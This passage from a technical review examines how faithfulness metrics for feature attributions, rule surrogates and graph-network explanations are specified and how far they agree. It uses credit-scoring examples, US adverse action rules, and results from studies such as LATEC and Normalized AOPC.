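The baseline is part of the comparisons, so changing it can change which feature ranks first. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, give an example from simulated credit records. Their model consists of decision trees, but their attribution method needs only the model's scores, so it would also work for a neural network. They compare a refused applicant with applicants who narrowly passed, and divide the difference in score among six groups of features.

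The applicant had recently fallen seriously behind on a debt and was using 53% of the available revolving credit, such as credit cards. When Sudjianto and Burakov compared the applicant with a broad sample of applicants who narrowly passed, the late payments contributed most to the difference. They then used the same model to compare the same applicant with passing applicants who had more similar payment histories and were using 27% of their credit on average. In this comparison, credit use contributed most to the difference.

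Replacing features can also create impossible records, such as the 24-year-old with 30 years of employment. Credit utilisation is the balance divided by the credit limit, so changing only the utilisation makes the record inconsistent. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by replacing all three fields together, but they don't check whether combinations across different groups are plausible.

Marking a feature as missing is not neutral. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that the model then applies whatever it learnt from records with missing data, so its prediction may differ from its average prediction over the values the feature could have taken.

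An input that is unfamiliar to the network is different from one that looks odd to people. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) note in *Normalized AOPC* that deleting words often leaves nonsense, which shouldn't in itself matter for faithfulness. The concern is that the network's score may fall because the input is unfamiliar, as it did in the ROAR control experiment. For most of their language models, they replaced words with a placeholder for hidden text. GPT-2 has no such placeholder, so they used its end-of-text marker instead. Even a single study may therefore need different baselines for different networks.

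Sarpong and Commey distinguish two general ways to fill in removed features. The marginal method takes values from a reference distribution regardless of the remaining features. The conditional method takes only values that occur with the remaining features. The two methods are equivalent only if the features are independent.

Each method has a drawback, as a very small network shows. Suppose the network's score equals feature 1, feature 2 always equals feature 1 in the data, and both equal 1 for half of all applicants. For an applicant with both features, the Shapley attribution is (0.5, 0) with the marginal method and (0.25, 0.25) with the conditional method. The marginal method correctly gives no credit to feature 2, which the network ignores, but the tester has to invent applicants who have one feature without the other. The conditional method uses only realistic applicants, but it credits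 feature 2 because feature 1 can be inferred from it.

Both answers are valid. The marginal answer suits a developer who wants to know which inputs the network uses, while the conditional answer suits someone who wants to know which information helps predict the network's output. The conditional method is harder to use because the tester has to estimate how all the features vary together.

### Probabilities, log-odds and signs

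The tester must also choose a scale for the score. It can be a probability p or the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which many networks compute first and then convert to a probability. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of 0, and 0.99 to about 4.6.

For a single applicant and a fixed baseline, the choice between probability and log-odds can't change which of two rationales has the higher comprehensiveness, because a lower probability always means lower log-odds. But it can change which method scores higher when the tester averages over several applicants. Suppose a network refuses two applicants, each with a probability of 0.99. Removing method A's rationales lowers the probability to 0.6 for both. Removing method B's rationales leaves the first applicant at 0.99 and lowers the second to 0.1.

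| Scale | Average drop, method A | Average drop, method B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.39 | 0.445 |
| Log-odds | 4.19 | 3.40 |

Method B ranks higher when the metric uses probability, but method A ranks higher when it uses log-odds, because a drop in probability from 0.99 to 0.6 is much larger on the log-odds scale.

Averaging over several baseline values raises the same problem. In an example from Sudjianto and Burakov, the log-odds are equally likely to be 0 or 4. Their average is 2, but converting them to probabilities, averaging those and converting back to log-odds gives 1.05. An attribution method and a metric that average on different scales can therefore disagree even if they use the same baseline values.

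Comprehensiveness, unlike PGI, rewards only falls in the model's score, so its result can depend on how a tester treats signs when turning an attribution into a rationale. Suppose a large debt raises an applicant's refusal score by 0.3, a high income lowers it by 0.4, and the attribution (0.3, −0.4) reports both effects exactly. Ranking the features by signed value puts debt first and gives a comprehensiveness of 0.3. Ranking them by absolute size puts income first and gives −0.4, a poor result for an attribution that is exactly right.

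### Normalized AOPC and comparisons across networks

Researchers also use AOPC to compare networks, for example to argue that a new way of training makes a network's explanations more faithful. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading machine learning venues that make such comparisons, and showed that the comparisons can mislead even when every explanation is perfect.

The simplest example from Edin and colleagues uses two networks that each compute a weighted sum of four features, with weights (0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4) in the first and (0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2) in the second. For an input with every feature equal to 1, these weights are also the correct attributions. Removing features from the largest attribution to the smallest lowers the first network's score by a cumulative 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. The second network's score falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average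 of 0.9. Edin and colleagues leave the starting point, where the drop is 0, out of the average, while Samek and colleagues include it. The second network gets a higher AOPC only because it relies mostly on one feature.

The way a network combines features also limits the scores any ranking can reach. Edin and colleagues compared a network that requires only one of two features with one that requires both. On the same input, the possible scores run from 0.325 to 0.6 for the first network and from 0.65 to 0.925 for the second, so the worst ranking for the second network scores higher than the best ranking for the first.

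Normalized AOPC corrects for this by placing each score between the lowest and highest values that any ordering of the features could achieve for that network and input:

Normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

In our loan network, the Shapley ranking had an AOPC of 0.425 and the occlusion ranking had 0.275. The AOPCs of all six possible orderings range from 0.25 to 0.425. Normalising to this range gives scores of 1 for the Shapley ranking and about 0.14 for the occlusion ranking. The Shapley ranking has the highest AOPC possible for this network, although 0.425 looks mediocre by itself.

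Edin and colleagues found similar differences in real networks, using twelve language models, five text datasets and eight attribution methods. On short Yelp reviews, the highest achievable AOPC was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first model but poor for the second.

Normalisation often changed the order of the models but had less effect on the order of the attribution methods. Edin and colleagues measured this with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. Across the datasets and two versions of the metric, the correlation between the raw and normalised rankings ranged from 0.25 to 1 for models and from 0.81 to 0.99 for attribution methods. The smaller effect on methods is expected, because for a single text and model, normalisation subtracts the same lowest value from every method's score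 and divides by the same range, which leaves their order unchanged. The order can change only when researchers average scores over texts with different limits.

Edin and colleagues recommend normalising scores when comparing networks or interpreting a score in isolation, but not when only ranking methods for one network. They add that they didn't test enough models and tasks to rule out exceptions.

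Finding the exact limits requires trying every ordering, and a 12-word text has about 479 million. Edin and colleagues therefore also offer an approximation, beam search, which builds orderings one word at a time and keeps only the few most promising at each step. Keeping five orderings was enough for most of their datasets, and a text with 100 features then took about a minute on a powerful graphics processor. The AG-News dataset of news articles required keeping 1,000, possibly because some words affect the prediction only when removed together.

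Differences between models remained after normalisation. On longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for one model trained on film reviews and 0.44 for another. Edin and colleagues suspect that the second model combines words in ways that break the attribution methods' assumptions, but they didn't examine its internal workings.

Normalisation also does not change the other choices in the specification. The limits are computed from the same altered texts as the raw scores, so unfamiliar inputs can distort both. An ordering found by searching for the highest AOPC would get a perfect normalised score by construction. A high score means a ranking is close to the best one *for this metric*, and the tester still has to decide whether the metric tests the right claim.

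### What US credit rules settle and what they leave open

Shanklin and colleagues test their approach on the notices that US lenders send to refused applicants, which must state the principal reasons accurately. In its official interpretation, the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, requires no specific number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against them. Shanklin and colleagues add that a lender may not omit a principal reason, and that the interpretation prescribes no single method for choosing reasons.

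The regulator stated in 2022 that these duties apply equally to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but Shanklin and colleagues point out that the withdrawal didn't alter the statute or the official interpretation. A 2026 change to the regulation also kept the notice requirement.

The notices are supposed to educate applicants as well as discourage discrimination. The legislative history in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* gives examples of reasons applicants would benefit from knowing, such as a recent job change or too much existing debt.

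For their case study, Shanklin and colleagues chose a method from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on it. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, explain a refusal in three steps:

1. Choose an approved applicant, real or hypothetical, as the reference.
2. Use the Shapley method, with the reference's values as the baseline, to divide the difference in log-odds of default between the two applicants among the factors.
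3. Report the factors with the largest shares as the principal reasons.

Nair and colleagues present this method as a way to generate explanations, but Shanklin and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to choosing the notice that scores best on a variant of faithfulness correlation. The comparisons replace groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values. A notice scores well if the log-odds fall furthest when those groups contain many of the factors the notice names. A lender that adopts the method therefore also adopts a faithfulness specification, even if it has not considered the alternatives.

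The credit rules give some guidance on which reference to use. A notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, so it makes sense to compare the applicant with the standard for approval. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. A reference close to the cut-off also shows applicants where they fell short, which serves the educational purpose. Nair and colleagues allow such a reference, but their illustration uses a much more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of every feature.

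This guidance narrows the choice but doesn't settle it. The other example method in the official interpretation uses the average of all applicants. Sudjianto and Burakov compared two sets of reference applicants who had all narrowly passed, and the leading reason still changed from late payments to credit use. They add that grouping features can leave the stated reason ambiguous, because a large share for revolving credit could reflect high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit.

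The rules are less helpful for factors that act together. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high credit utilisation raise the log-odds by 4, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Nair and colleagues' method splits the joint effect equally, so the history and the utilisation get 2 each, and a notice with two reasons names the late payments and the enquiries. But correcting the utilisation alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If the utilisation figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

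Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would work in this case but fail in others. In our loan network, correcting only the debt or only the work history changes nothing, so this rule would rank renting a home as the main reason. The Shapley method works better for that applicant because it ranks the debt and the work history first.

A longer notice sometimes avoids the problem. In the example from Shanklin and colleagues, a notice with four reasons would name all four factors. But real credit models usually have more factors than a notice has room for, so the lender must decide whether a "principal reason" is one that accounts for a large share of the difference or one whose correction would help the applicant most. Shanklin and colleagues find considerations on both sides and leave this question open. They also leave open how to justify the method's assessment and aggregation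 rules.

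## How much do the metrics disagree in experiments, and which can be trusted?

Experiments confirm that faithfulness metrics often rank the same attributions differently, and none of the metrics in the main comparative studies was dependable on every dataset and network. But metrics that change the input in similar ways tend to produce similar rankings, and a few explanations do badly on almost every metric. Researchers usually don't know which ranking is right, so they test the metrics indirectly by checking how consistent the scores are, scoring deliberately useless explanations, and using networks so simple that the correct attribution follows from the network's formula.

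### The main comparative studies

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne et al., 2019) studied one image network in depth. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr, Fatsi et al., 2023) used tables of data, including credit records. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision* (Stassin, Englebert et al.) looked for image metrics that duplicate one another, and *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau et al., 2024) compared results across eight image collections. The largest comparison is in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth et al., 2024), whose LATEC benchmark covers 7,560 combinations of data, network, attribution method and metric.

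| Study | Data | Networks | Attribution methods | Faithfulness metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomsett and colleagues | 1 image collection | 1 | 4, plus an edge detector | 3 |
| Barr and colleagues | 5 tables | 2 per table | 3, each with 4 baselines, plus random numbers | 3 |
| Stassin and colleagues | 2 image collections | 3 | 9, plus 3 useless ones | 6 |
| Gevaert and colleagues | 8 image collections | 1 per collection | 17 | 12 |
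| Klein and colleagues | 9 collections of images, 3D scans and point clouds | 3 per collection | 17 | 11 |

Earlier evaluations were much narrower. Klein and colleagues list 18 of them, all on images. Ten used at most two metrics, including two that used none. The 18 studies also reached conflicting conclusions about Grad-CAM, a popular method that uses a late layer of the network to highlight regions of an image. Metric names are inconsistent too. The "sufficiency" metric in LATEC checks whether inputs with similar attributions receive the same prediction, so it shares only a name with the sufficiency metric of DeYoung and colleagues.

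### How far different metrics agree

The 11 faithfulness metrics in LATEC often rank the same attribution method differently, which suggests that they don't all measure the same thing. Klein and colleagues tested whether each method's ranks were closer together than random ranks would be. On images, they were significantly closer in only 44% of cases on average, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The figure ranged from 0% for occlusion to 100% for expected gradients, a relative of integrated gradients that uses a sample of baselines instead of one. For the two convolutional networks, a method's ranks had an average standard deviation of about 3.3, compared with about 4 for ranks drawn at random from 1 to 14.

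The table below shows some of LATEC's combined ranks for images, where 1 is the best of 17. Pixel flipping and region perturbation are versions of the deletion test, but region perturbation removes square patches instead of individual pixels. DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values, and LRP attention filters a transformer's attention weights by relevance.

| Attribution method | Faithfulness correlation | Pixel flipping | Region perturbation | Insertion | ROAD | Infidelity |
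|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| Occlusion | 2 | 16 | 3 | 12 | 8 | 14 |
| LRP attention | 16 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| LIME | 14 | 17 | 16 | 17 | 10 | 16 |

Occlusion scores far better than LRP attention on faithfulness correlation and far worse on pixel flipping. Klein and colleagues suggest that this is because occlusion computes attributions by covering whole regions of an image, so it does well when the metric also removes regions and badly when the metric removes pixels.

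LIME's ranks are more consistent, possibly because its attributions were poor. Klein and colleagues list only ten altered copies of the input per explanation, very few for an image divided into roughly 200 patches. The low ranks are therefore weak evidence of how LIME would perform with more copies, but they do suggest that most of the metrics can detect a very bad attribution for an image.

Stassin and colleagues averaged each metric's scores over 2,000 images for each of 12 explanation methods, then correlated the metrics with one another. No pair of faithfulness metrics correlated significantly for all three networks. The closest pair was faithfulness correlation and faithfulness estimate, which both correlate attributions with drops in the score. Their Kendall correlations were 0.82 and 0.73 for the two networks trained on ImageNet photographs, but the agreement wasn't significant for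 the third network. By comparison, two metrics of explanation stability had correlations between 0.88 and 1. Each correlation was calculated from only 12 methods, so the significance test could easily miss moderate agreement.

Barr and colleagues compared PGI with two less common metrics. Ablation removes features in the order of their attributions and measures how much the model's predictive performance declines. Bottleneck distance compares the overall shape of each method's explanations with those of the other methods, and the method most like the rest scores best. They conclude that there is little consensus on faithfulness, but on each of the five datasets, ablation and PGI ranked the same three combinations of method and baseline highest, in the same order.

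Bottleneck distance differed most from the other two metrics, sharing none of its top three with either of them on two datasets. Barr and colleagues acknowledge that it incorporates no notion of faithfulness and would probably select a poor explanation if most of the candidates were poor. Its disagreement with PGI is therefore weak evidence that *faithfulness* metrics disagree.

LATEC shows the same grouping by mechanism. Pixel flipping, insertion and deletion tended to produce similar rankings, as did faithfulness correlation and faithfulness estimate. ROAD, which fills in removed pixels so that the result should be closer to the images the network was trained on, correlated negatively with the ordinary deletion metrics.

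Klein and colleagues respond to the disagreement by using many metrics and reporting the average and spread of each method's ranks. The spread is useful, but the average depends on which metrics the researcher includes. Adding three more versions of deletion, for example, would improve the average rank of every method that does well on deletion. The average also combines metrics that test different claims, so readers can't infer from a good average rank which claim about the network is accurate.

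### What happens when the settings change

Changing a metric's settings can also change how it ranks explanation methods. Tomsett and colleagues removed pixels in order of relevance from the small photographs in CIFAR-10. Gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel by its gradient, ranked best when they replaced the removed pixels with the average colour, but SHAP ranked best when they used random colours.

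Stassin and colleagues compared four baselines: black, white and two kinds of random value. Only selectivity, which removes patches, gave similar rankings across all four, with correlations above 0.85. For pixel flipping, the rankings from two baselines sometimes had a correlation below 0.2.

PGI's ranking of explanations can depend on how many features receive noise. Barr and colleagues tested it on a dataset of emails with 57 features, using integrated gradients with several baselines. One baseline ranked first when up to 11 features received noise, another from 12 to 41, and a third above 41. With their default type of noise, random numbers ranked above one of the real attributions. Barr and colleagues note that there is no theoretical reason to choose any particular number of features.

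Gevaert and colleagues got more reassuring results on ImageNet when they replaced pixels with the average colour, random values or a blurred copy. They found correlations between 0.54 and 0.92 for the same metric under different replacements, and concluded that the replacements mostly provide redundant information.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict that of Stassin and colleagues, because the two studies calculated different correlations. Gevaert and colleagues took one attribution method at a time and compared its scores across images. For some images, the prediction probably changes a lot whatever the tester removes, so those images would get high scores with any baseline. Stassin and colleagues compared average scores across attribution methods, which is what matters to someone choosing a method.

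The results of Tomsett and colleagues support the idea that some predictions are fragile. Images that lost a lot of their score when the most relevant pixels were deleted first also tended to lose a lot when the least relevant were deleted first. The correlation between the two drops across images was positive for every method, from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for SHAP. If deletion measured only the faithfulness of the ranking, the correlation would be negative, because a large drop in the first order would go with a small drop in the second.

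### Consistency from one input to the next

*Validity* is the extent to which a metric measures what it should, and *reliability* is the consistency of its results. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) points out that reliability is necessary for validity but doesn't guarantee it.

Tomsett and colleagues borrowed their tests of reliability from psychology. They treated each image as a judge who ranks the attribution methods, and measured how well the judges agreed with Krippendorff's alpha:

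α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 1 means that every image produces the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings are no more alike than random ones. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value Tomsett and colleagues found was 0.48, for deletion with removed pixels replaced by the average colour. It fell to 0.22 when random colours were used instead. For a metric that correlates each pixel's attribution with the effect of removing it, alpha was between 0.04 and 0.18.

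Gevaert and colleagues also found low values for most metrics. Rankings were usually most consistent on the two simplest datasets, handwritten digits and small pictures of clothes, but consistency didn't simply decline as the images became larger.

A low alpha shows that a method's average score over a dataset is a poor guide to which explanation is best for a particular person or image. It doesn't prove that the metric is wrong, because the most faithful method can differ from one input to the next. In our loan network, the occlusion and Shapley attributions differ for the applicant with a large debt and a short work history. For an applicant with the same debt but a long work history, both methods give (0.8, 0, 0.1). A perfectly accurate metric would give the two methods different scores for the first applicant and equal scores for the second.

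*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* describes another test, which requires images that score high with one attribution method to score high with the others too. In Tomsett and colleagues' experiments, the average correlation between methods ranged from 0.13 to 0.67, depending on the metric and its settings. Passing this test is limited evidence that a metric can be trusted, because images with fragile predictions would produce the same pattern.

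### Which results depend on the data

The best attribution method varies with the data. Gevaert and colleagues compared DeepSHAP with DeepLIFT, the method it builds on, which needs less computation. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP scored better for 60% to 80% of images on most metrics. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-10, and on the handwritten digits DeepLIFT scored better for a majority of images on almost every metric.

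Klein and colleagues recommend expected gradients as a first choice, saying it consistently ranks among the top methods for faithfulness and robustness. Their results support this for images, where expected gradients had the second-best average rank for faithfulness. On point clouds, which represent objects as sets of points in space, its average rank was 8.0 out of 14, behind seven other methods. LIME had the best average rank there, again using only ten altered copies per explanation, this time for about 1,000 points. It is hard to see how LIME could estimate the influence of so many points from ten copies, so this result casts some doubt on the metrics as well as the recommendation.

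The figures for 3D scans may also be unreliable. Three of the metrics produced the same ranking of all 17 methods, even though one of them correlated negatively with the other two on images. Tied scores or a fault in the computation could explain this.

Two more results changed between studies:

- In the study by Tomsett and colleagues, removing the least relevant pixels first almost reversed the ranking of methods produced by removing the most relevant first. Gevaert and colleagues found that the two orders provide largely the same information, and suggest using only one to save time.
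- Hooker and colleagues found that VarGrad and a squared version of SmoothGrad clearly improved attributions. Klein and colleagues tried VarGrad and SmoothGrad and found no substantial improvement in faithfulness.

Pereira and colleagues tested LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation on 32 tabular datasets. They compared cases that every model predicted correctly with cases that every model got wrong, and found that correct predictions didn't always have better explanations. Dataset complexity and feature distribution seemed to matter more. This extends the dependence on data from images to tables, but the study did not include neural networks, so it supports the results above only indirectly.

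### Useless explanations as controls

A simple way to test a metric is to see how it scores an explanation that doesn't depend on the network. Stassin and colleagues used three such explanations: random values, the output of an edge detector, and a blob fixed at the centre of the image. They expected a good faithfulness metric to rank all three near the bottom, but no metric did so consistently. Pixel flipping and selectivity both gave random values a good rank for one type of network. One metric ranked the central blob best on one dataset and worst on another.

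Random values are the cleanest of the three controls, because they have no systematic connection with the image or the network. Photographs often have their main subject near the centre, so a central blob may cover many of the pixels that the network uses. Edges can matter to a network too. A useless method based on either may therefore happen to produce a fairly accurate attribution, and a metric that scores it highly isn't necessarily flawed.

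Edge detection also did surprisingly well in experiments by Tomsett and colleagues, ranking among the best methods when the least relevant pixels were replaced first. They suggest this is because the edge detector gives low relevance to large areas of plain colour, and replacing those with the average colour removes little information.

A control can show that a metric is unsuitable but not that it is valid, because a metric might rank random values last and still put the real methods in the wrong order. Gevaert and colleagues found that, on handwritten digits, most attribution methods beat random values on nearly every metric, yet the metrics often had low correlations with one another.

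Researchers can also randomise the network instead of the explanation. If they replace its weights with random numbers and the attributions hardly change, the attributions cannot depend on what the network has learnt. Gevaert and colleagues counted a method as failing when its attributions before and after randomisation had a correlation above 0.2. Guided backpropagation failed on every dataset, while XRAI, which assigns importance to regions of an image, passed on handwritten digits and failed on other datasets. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since Stassin and colleagues found that random values, which change every time, also do well on this kind of test.

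### Networks and images with known answers

Linear models come closest to providing known correct explanations against which to test the metrics. A linear model's score is a weighted sum of the features, so each feature's contribution is its value multiplied by its weight. Barr and colleagues calculated these contributions for a model trained on artificial data, then shuffled the explanations of a quarter, half, three quarters and finally all of the records, so that more and more records had another record's explanation. The score from a good faithfulness metric should fall steadily as more explanations are shuffled.

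Only ablation changed steadily as the researchers shuffled more records. Bottleneck distance barely changed until they had shuffled more than half, and PGI didn't decline steadily. This is useful evidence for ablation, but ablation measures predictive performance, so it also depends on whether the model's predictions are correct. If a network relies on a misleading feature, removing that feature could improve its performance. An attribution that correctly identified the feature would then get a worse ablation score.

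PGI may fail because it measures a different kind of influence than the answer key does. In a linear model, the effect of adding noise to a feature depends on the feature's weight and not on its current value. A feature with a large weight and a value of 0 contributes nothing, so its attribution in the answer key is 0, but adding noise to it changes the score a lot.

Success on a linear model may not carry over to a trained network, because linear models lack the interactions that cause many of the disagreements. Suppose a loan network's score is 0.1 + 0.5·x1 + 0.3·x2 + 0.1·x3. For an applicant with all three features, occlusion and the Shapley method both give (0.5, 0.3, 0.1), and infidelity is 0 whether the tester removes one feature, two or all three. A tester using only this model could not discover that the choice of removals matters, although that choice reversed the ranking in our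 original network.

Tomsett and colleagues ran into a similar problem. In early experiments, they generated images from simple rules so that they would know the correct attributions. This restricted them to very simple models, and the results showed little about how the metrics behaved with more complex models and data.

Another option is to keep the trained network and control what changes its answer. For a test called impact coverage, researchers add a small patch to an image that makes the network change its prediction. The patch caused the change, so a faithful attribution should highlight it. If P is the set of pixels in the patch and T is an equal number of top-ranked pixels,

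impact coverage = (number of pixels in both T and P) / (number of pixels in T or P)

A score of 1 means the attribution covers the patch exactly. Gevaert and colleagues used this test on three collections of larger images, where it ranked attribution methods more consistently than any other metric. It favoured methods that highlight broad regions, while deletion tended to favour those that pick out individual pixels.

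Gevaert and colleagues acknowledge that the patch's location only partly shows which pixels the network uses. The network may use only a few of the patch's pixels, in which case an attribution that highlights only those pixels is right but gets a low score. Such patches also tend to have strong contrasts, so a method that just finds high-contrast areas could score well. In a related design, researchers paste objects into background scenes and train a network to recognise either the object or the background. They know where the object is but not exactly which parts of it the network uses.

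### Choosing and checking a metric

No metric is reliable enough to use alone when choosing an explanation method. The choice should start with the claim the explanation makes. Tomsett et al. and Gevaert et al. both advise testing metrics on the network and data in question instead of relying on published rankings.

Testing a metric on random explanations is an easy first check. If the metric can't distinguish them from real attributions on the network in question, there is little reason to trust its ranking of the real ones. When there is a good reason to prefer one baseline, as there is for credit notices, the tester should use it. Otherwise it is safer to follow Stassin and colleagues in trying several, and to treat a ranking that changes with the baseline as unsettled.

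An average over a dataset may not show how often one method outscores another, so Gevaert and colleagues also report the share of images on which it does. If a method that needs more computation has a higher average but wins on only slightly more than half of the images, one that needs less may be just as useful.

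## How is faithfulness measured for extracted rules and graph explanations?

A rule list or other surrogate makes its own predictions, so a tester can compare them directly with the network's instead of removing features and measuring how the score changes. For a network that takes a graph as input, the explanation is usually a part of that graph. Testing it requires removing parts of the graph, so most of the earlier difficulties with removing features apply here too.

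### Fidelity and coverage

Researchers usually measure a surrogate by its fidelity, the rate at which it agrees with the network. For a single rule, they also report coverage, the share of inputs the rule applies to.

Suppose the loan network approves 950 of 1,000 applicants and refuses 50. The surrogate has one rule, "IF debt is over half of income AND years employed is under 2 THEN refuse", and approves everybody else.

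| | Surrogate approves | Surrogate refuses | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network approves 950 | 945 | 5 | 99.5% |
| Network refuses 50 | 40 | 10 | 20% |
| All 1,000 | 985 | 15 | 95.5% |

The surrogate has a fidelity of 95.5%, but it misses 40 of the network's 50 refusals, which are the decisions people most want explained. A surrogate that approved everybody would reach 95%. The refusal rule covers 15 applicants (1.5%), and the network refuses 10 of them. Readers therefore need the fidelity for each answer separately, as well as the coverage of each rule.

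Even perfect fidelity would not show that the surrogate reasons as the network does. Suppose the applicants in the test data who have large debts are exactly those who have missed a payment. If the network uses only missed payments and the surrogate uses only debt, they can agree on every applicant in the data. But the network would still refuse an applicant with a missed payment who read the surrogate's rule and paid off the debt. Treating fidelity as evidence about reasoning requires an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identified, namely that models with the same predictions reason in the same way.

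### Soundness and the mean-aggregation study

Soundness is a stricter requirement than fidelity. A rule is sound for a network if, on every possible input, the network also produces every conclusion that follows from the rule. Testers measure fidelity on a sample, while a proof of soundness also covers inputs outside the sample. A sound rule can still have low coverage or contain irrelevant conditions. For example, if a network refuses everyone with a large debt, the rule "IF large debt AND rents a home THEN refuse" is sound, although renting makes no difference.

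Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, looked for sound rules in graph neural networks. These networks give each node a list of numbers and update it, layer by layer, using the numbers of the node's neighbours. With mean aggregation, the network averages the neighbours' numbers. Morris and Horrocks allowed only weights of zero or more, which makes the network's behaviour easier to analyse.

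They first showed that rules can't always describe all of a network's behaviour. For example, one of these networks labels a node when at least half of its neighbours have a certain property, and first-order logic (the logic of "and", "not" and "there exists") cannot express that comparison. They therefore looked for sound rules that describe part of a network's behaviour.

Averaging severely limits what those rules can contain. Suppose the rule "anyone who advises a graduate student is a professor" is sound for a network. The network must then give the label "professor" to somebody who advises one graduate student and a million blank people, about whom the data record nothing else. The average over these advisees is almost the same as the average over one blank person. Since the network's score changes continuously with the average, the network must also give the label to somebody who advises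 only one blank person. The simpler rule "anyone who advises somebody is a professor" is therefore sound too, and the condition about graduate students is redundant.

Morris and Horrocks proved this for a broad class of rules whose conclusions still hold when new facts are added. Every sound rule in the class follows from simpler sound rules, which mention only the node's own labels and the types of link it has. To check one of these simpler rules, a program builds a tiny graph that meets the conditions and has one blank neighbour, then runs the network on it once. The network has no negative weights, so adding facts can't lower the conclusion's score, and this graph gives the lowest score of any that meets the conditions. If the network outputs the conclusion for this graph, it does so for all the others.

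The researchers trained five networks on each of seven datasets. LUBM describes universities, and the other six are for predicting missing links. The three whose names begin with "WN-" contain facts generated from known rules.

| Dataset | Possible rules checked | Sound rules with conditions (average) | Sound rules without conditions (average) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUBM | 383,670 | 11.6 | 2 | 91.5% |
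| FB237v1 | 56,169 | 136 | 29 | 71.8% |
| NELLv1 | 216,600 | 1 | 0 | 93.4% |
| WN18RRv1 | 360,448 | 0 | 0 | 95.5% |
| WN-hier | 360,448 | 22.6 | 0 | 99.8% |
| WN-hier_nmhier | 360,448 | 53.6 | 0 | 71.6% |
| WN-sym | 360,448 | 0.4 | 0 | 100% |

One rule that the networks learnt from LUBM has no conditions and labels everything as a publication. Publications in that dataset have no incoming links, so a network learns to label a node as a publication when it receives no information from neighbours. Without negative weights, it can't remove the label when information does arrive. The proof establishes that the networks follow this rule, which can't be detected from their accuracy of 91.5%.

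The restriction on weights probably contributed to the absurd rules, since an ordinary network could use negative weights to cancel the label. Consistent with this, ordinary mean-aggregation networks had a precision of 96.9% on LUBM, compared with 87.8% for the restricted ones. The finding is certain for the networks tested but may not hold for unrestricted ones.

The WN-sym result shows how demanding soundness is. The networks made no errors on the test set, yet almost none of the rules behind the data were sound for them. Morris and Horrocks note that earlier networks that summed the values from each node's neighbours instead of averaging them had recovered all of those rules.

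A sound rule always exists for a single prediction, because a program can list everything within the network's reach of the node as the rule's conditions. These rules averaged 25 conditions on LUBM, but a simpler rule was enough for all but 22 of 1,990 correct predictions. The search for simple rules grows exponentially with the number of labels and link types, and on FB237v1 the researchers could only check rules with at most one condition.

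### Necessary and sufficient subgraphs

Most methods for graph networks explain a prediction with a subgraph, a selection of the nodes and links. Testers score it with counterparts of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which show whether the prediction needs the subgraph and whether the subgraph is enough:

fidelity+ = s(G) − s(G without the subgraph)

fidelity− = s(G) − s(the subgraph alone)

Despite their names, fidelity+ and fidelity− measure a change in the score, not agreement with a surrogate. A high fidelity+ and a low fidelity− are better, and *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) subtracts fidelity− from fidelity+ to get a single number. If the score is 0.9 for the whole graph, 0.3 without the subgraph and 0.8 for the subgraph alone, fidelity+ is 0.6, fidelity− is 0.1 and the difference is 0.5.

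Sometimes only one of the fidelity tests makes sense. *PowerGraph* (2024) is a benchmark of electricity grids in which the correct explanation of a cascading failure is the set of lines that tripped. Those lines alone do not form a power grid, so the benchmark uses fidelity+ but not fidelity−.

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) examined seven faithfulness metrics in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*. They call an explanation strictly sufficient if no change to the rest of the graph alters the output, and strictly necessary if every change to the explanation alters it. Nobody can test every change, so each metric uses only some of them. One sets the features of the remaining nodes to zero, another deletes all the remaining links, and another deletes a random selection of them.

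The choice of which changes to test matters as much here as it does for feature attributions. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, depending on the network and the graph, a different choice can move an explanation's score across its entire possible range. They also compared three networks that select a subgraph and classify the input from it. When the changes included replacing the part of the graph outside the subgraph with the equivalent part of another graph, LECI scored 81 for sufficiency and GSAT scored 78. When the only changes were random link deletions, GSAT scored 84 and LECI scored 82. The results varied by up to 3 points between training runs, so this reversal is weaker evidence than the proof. Azzolin and colleagues conclude that a bank certifying its explanations as faithful should disclose which changes it tested.

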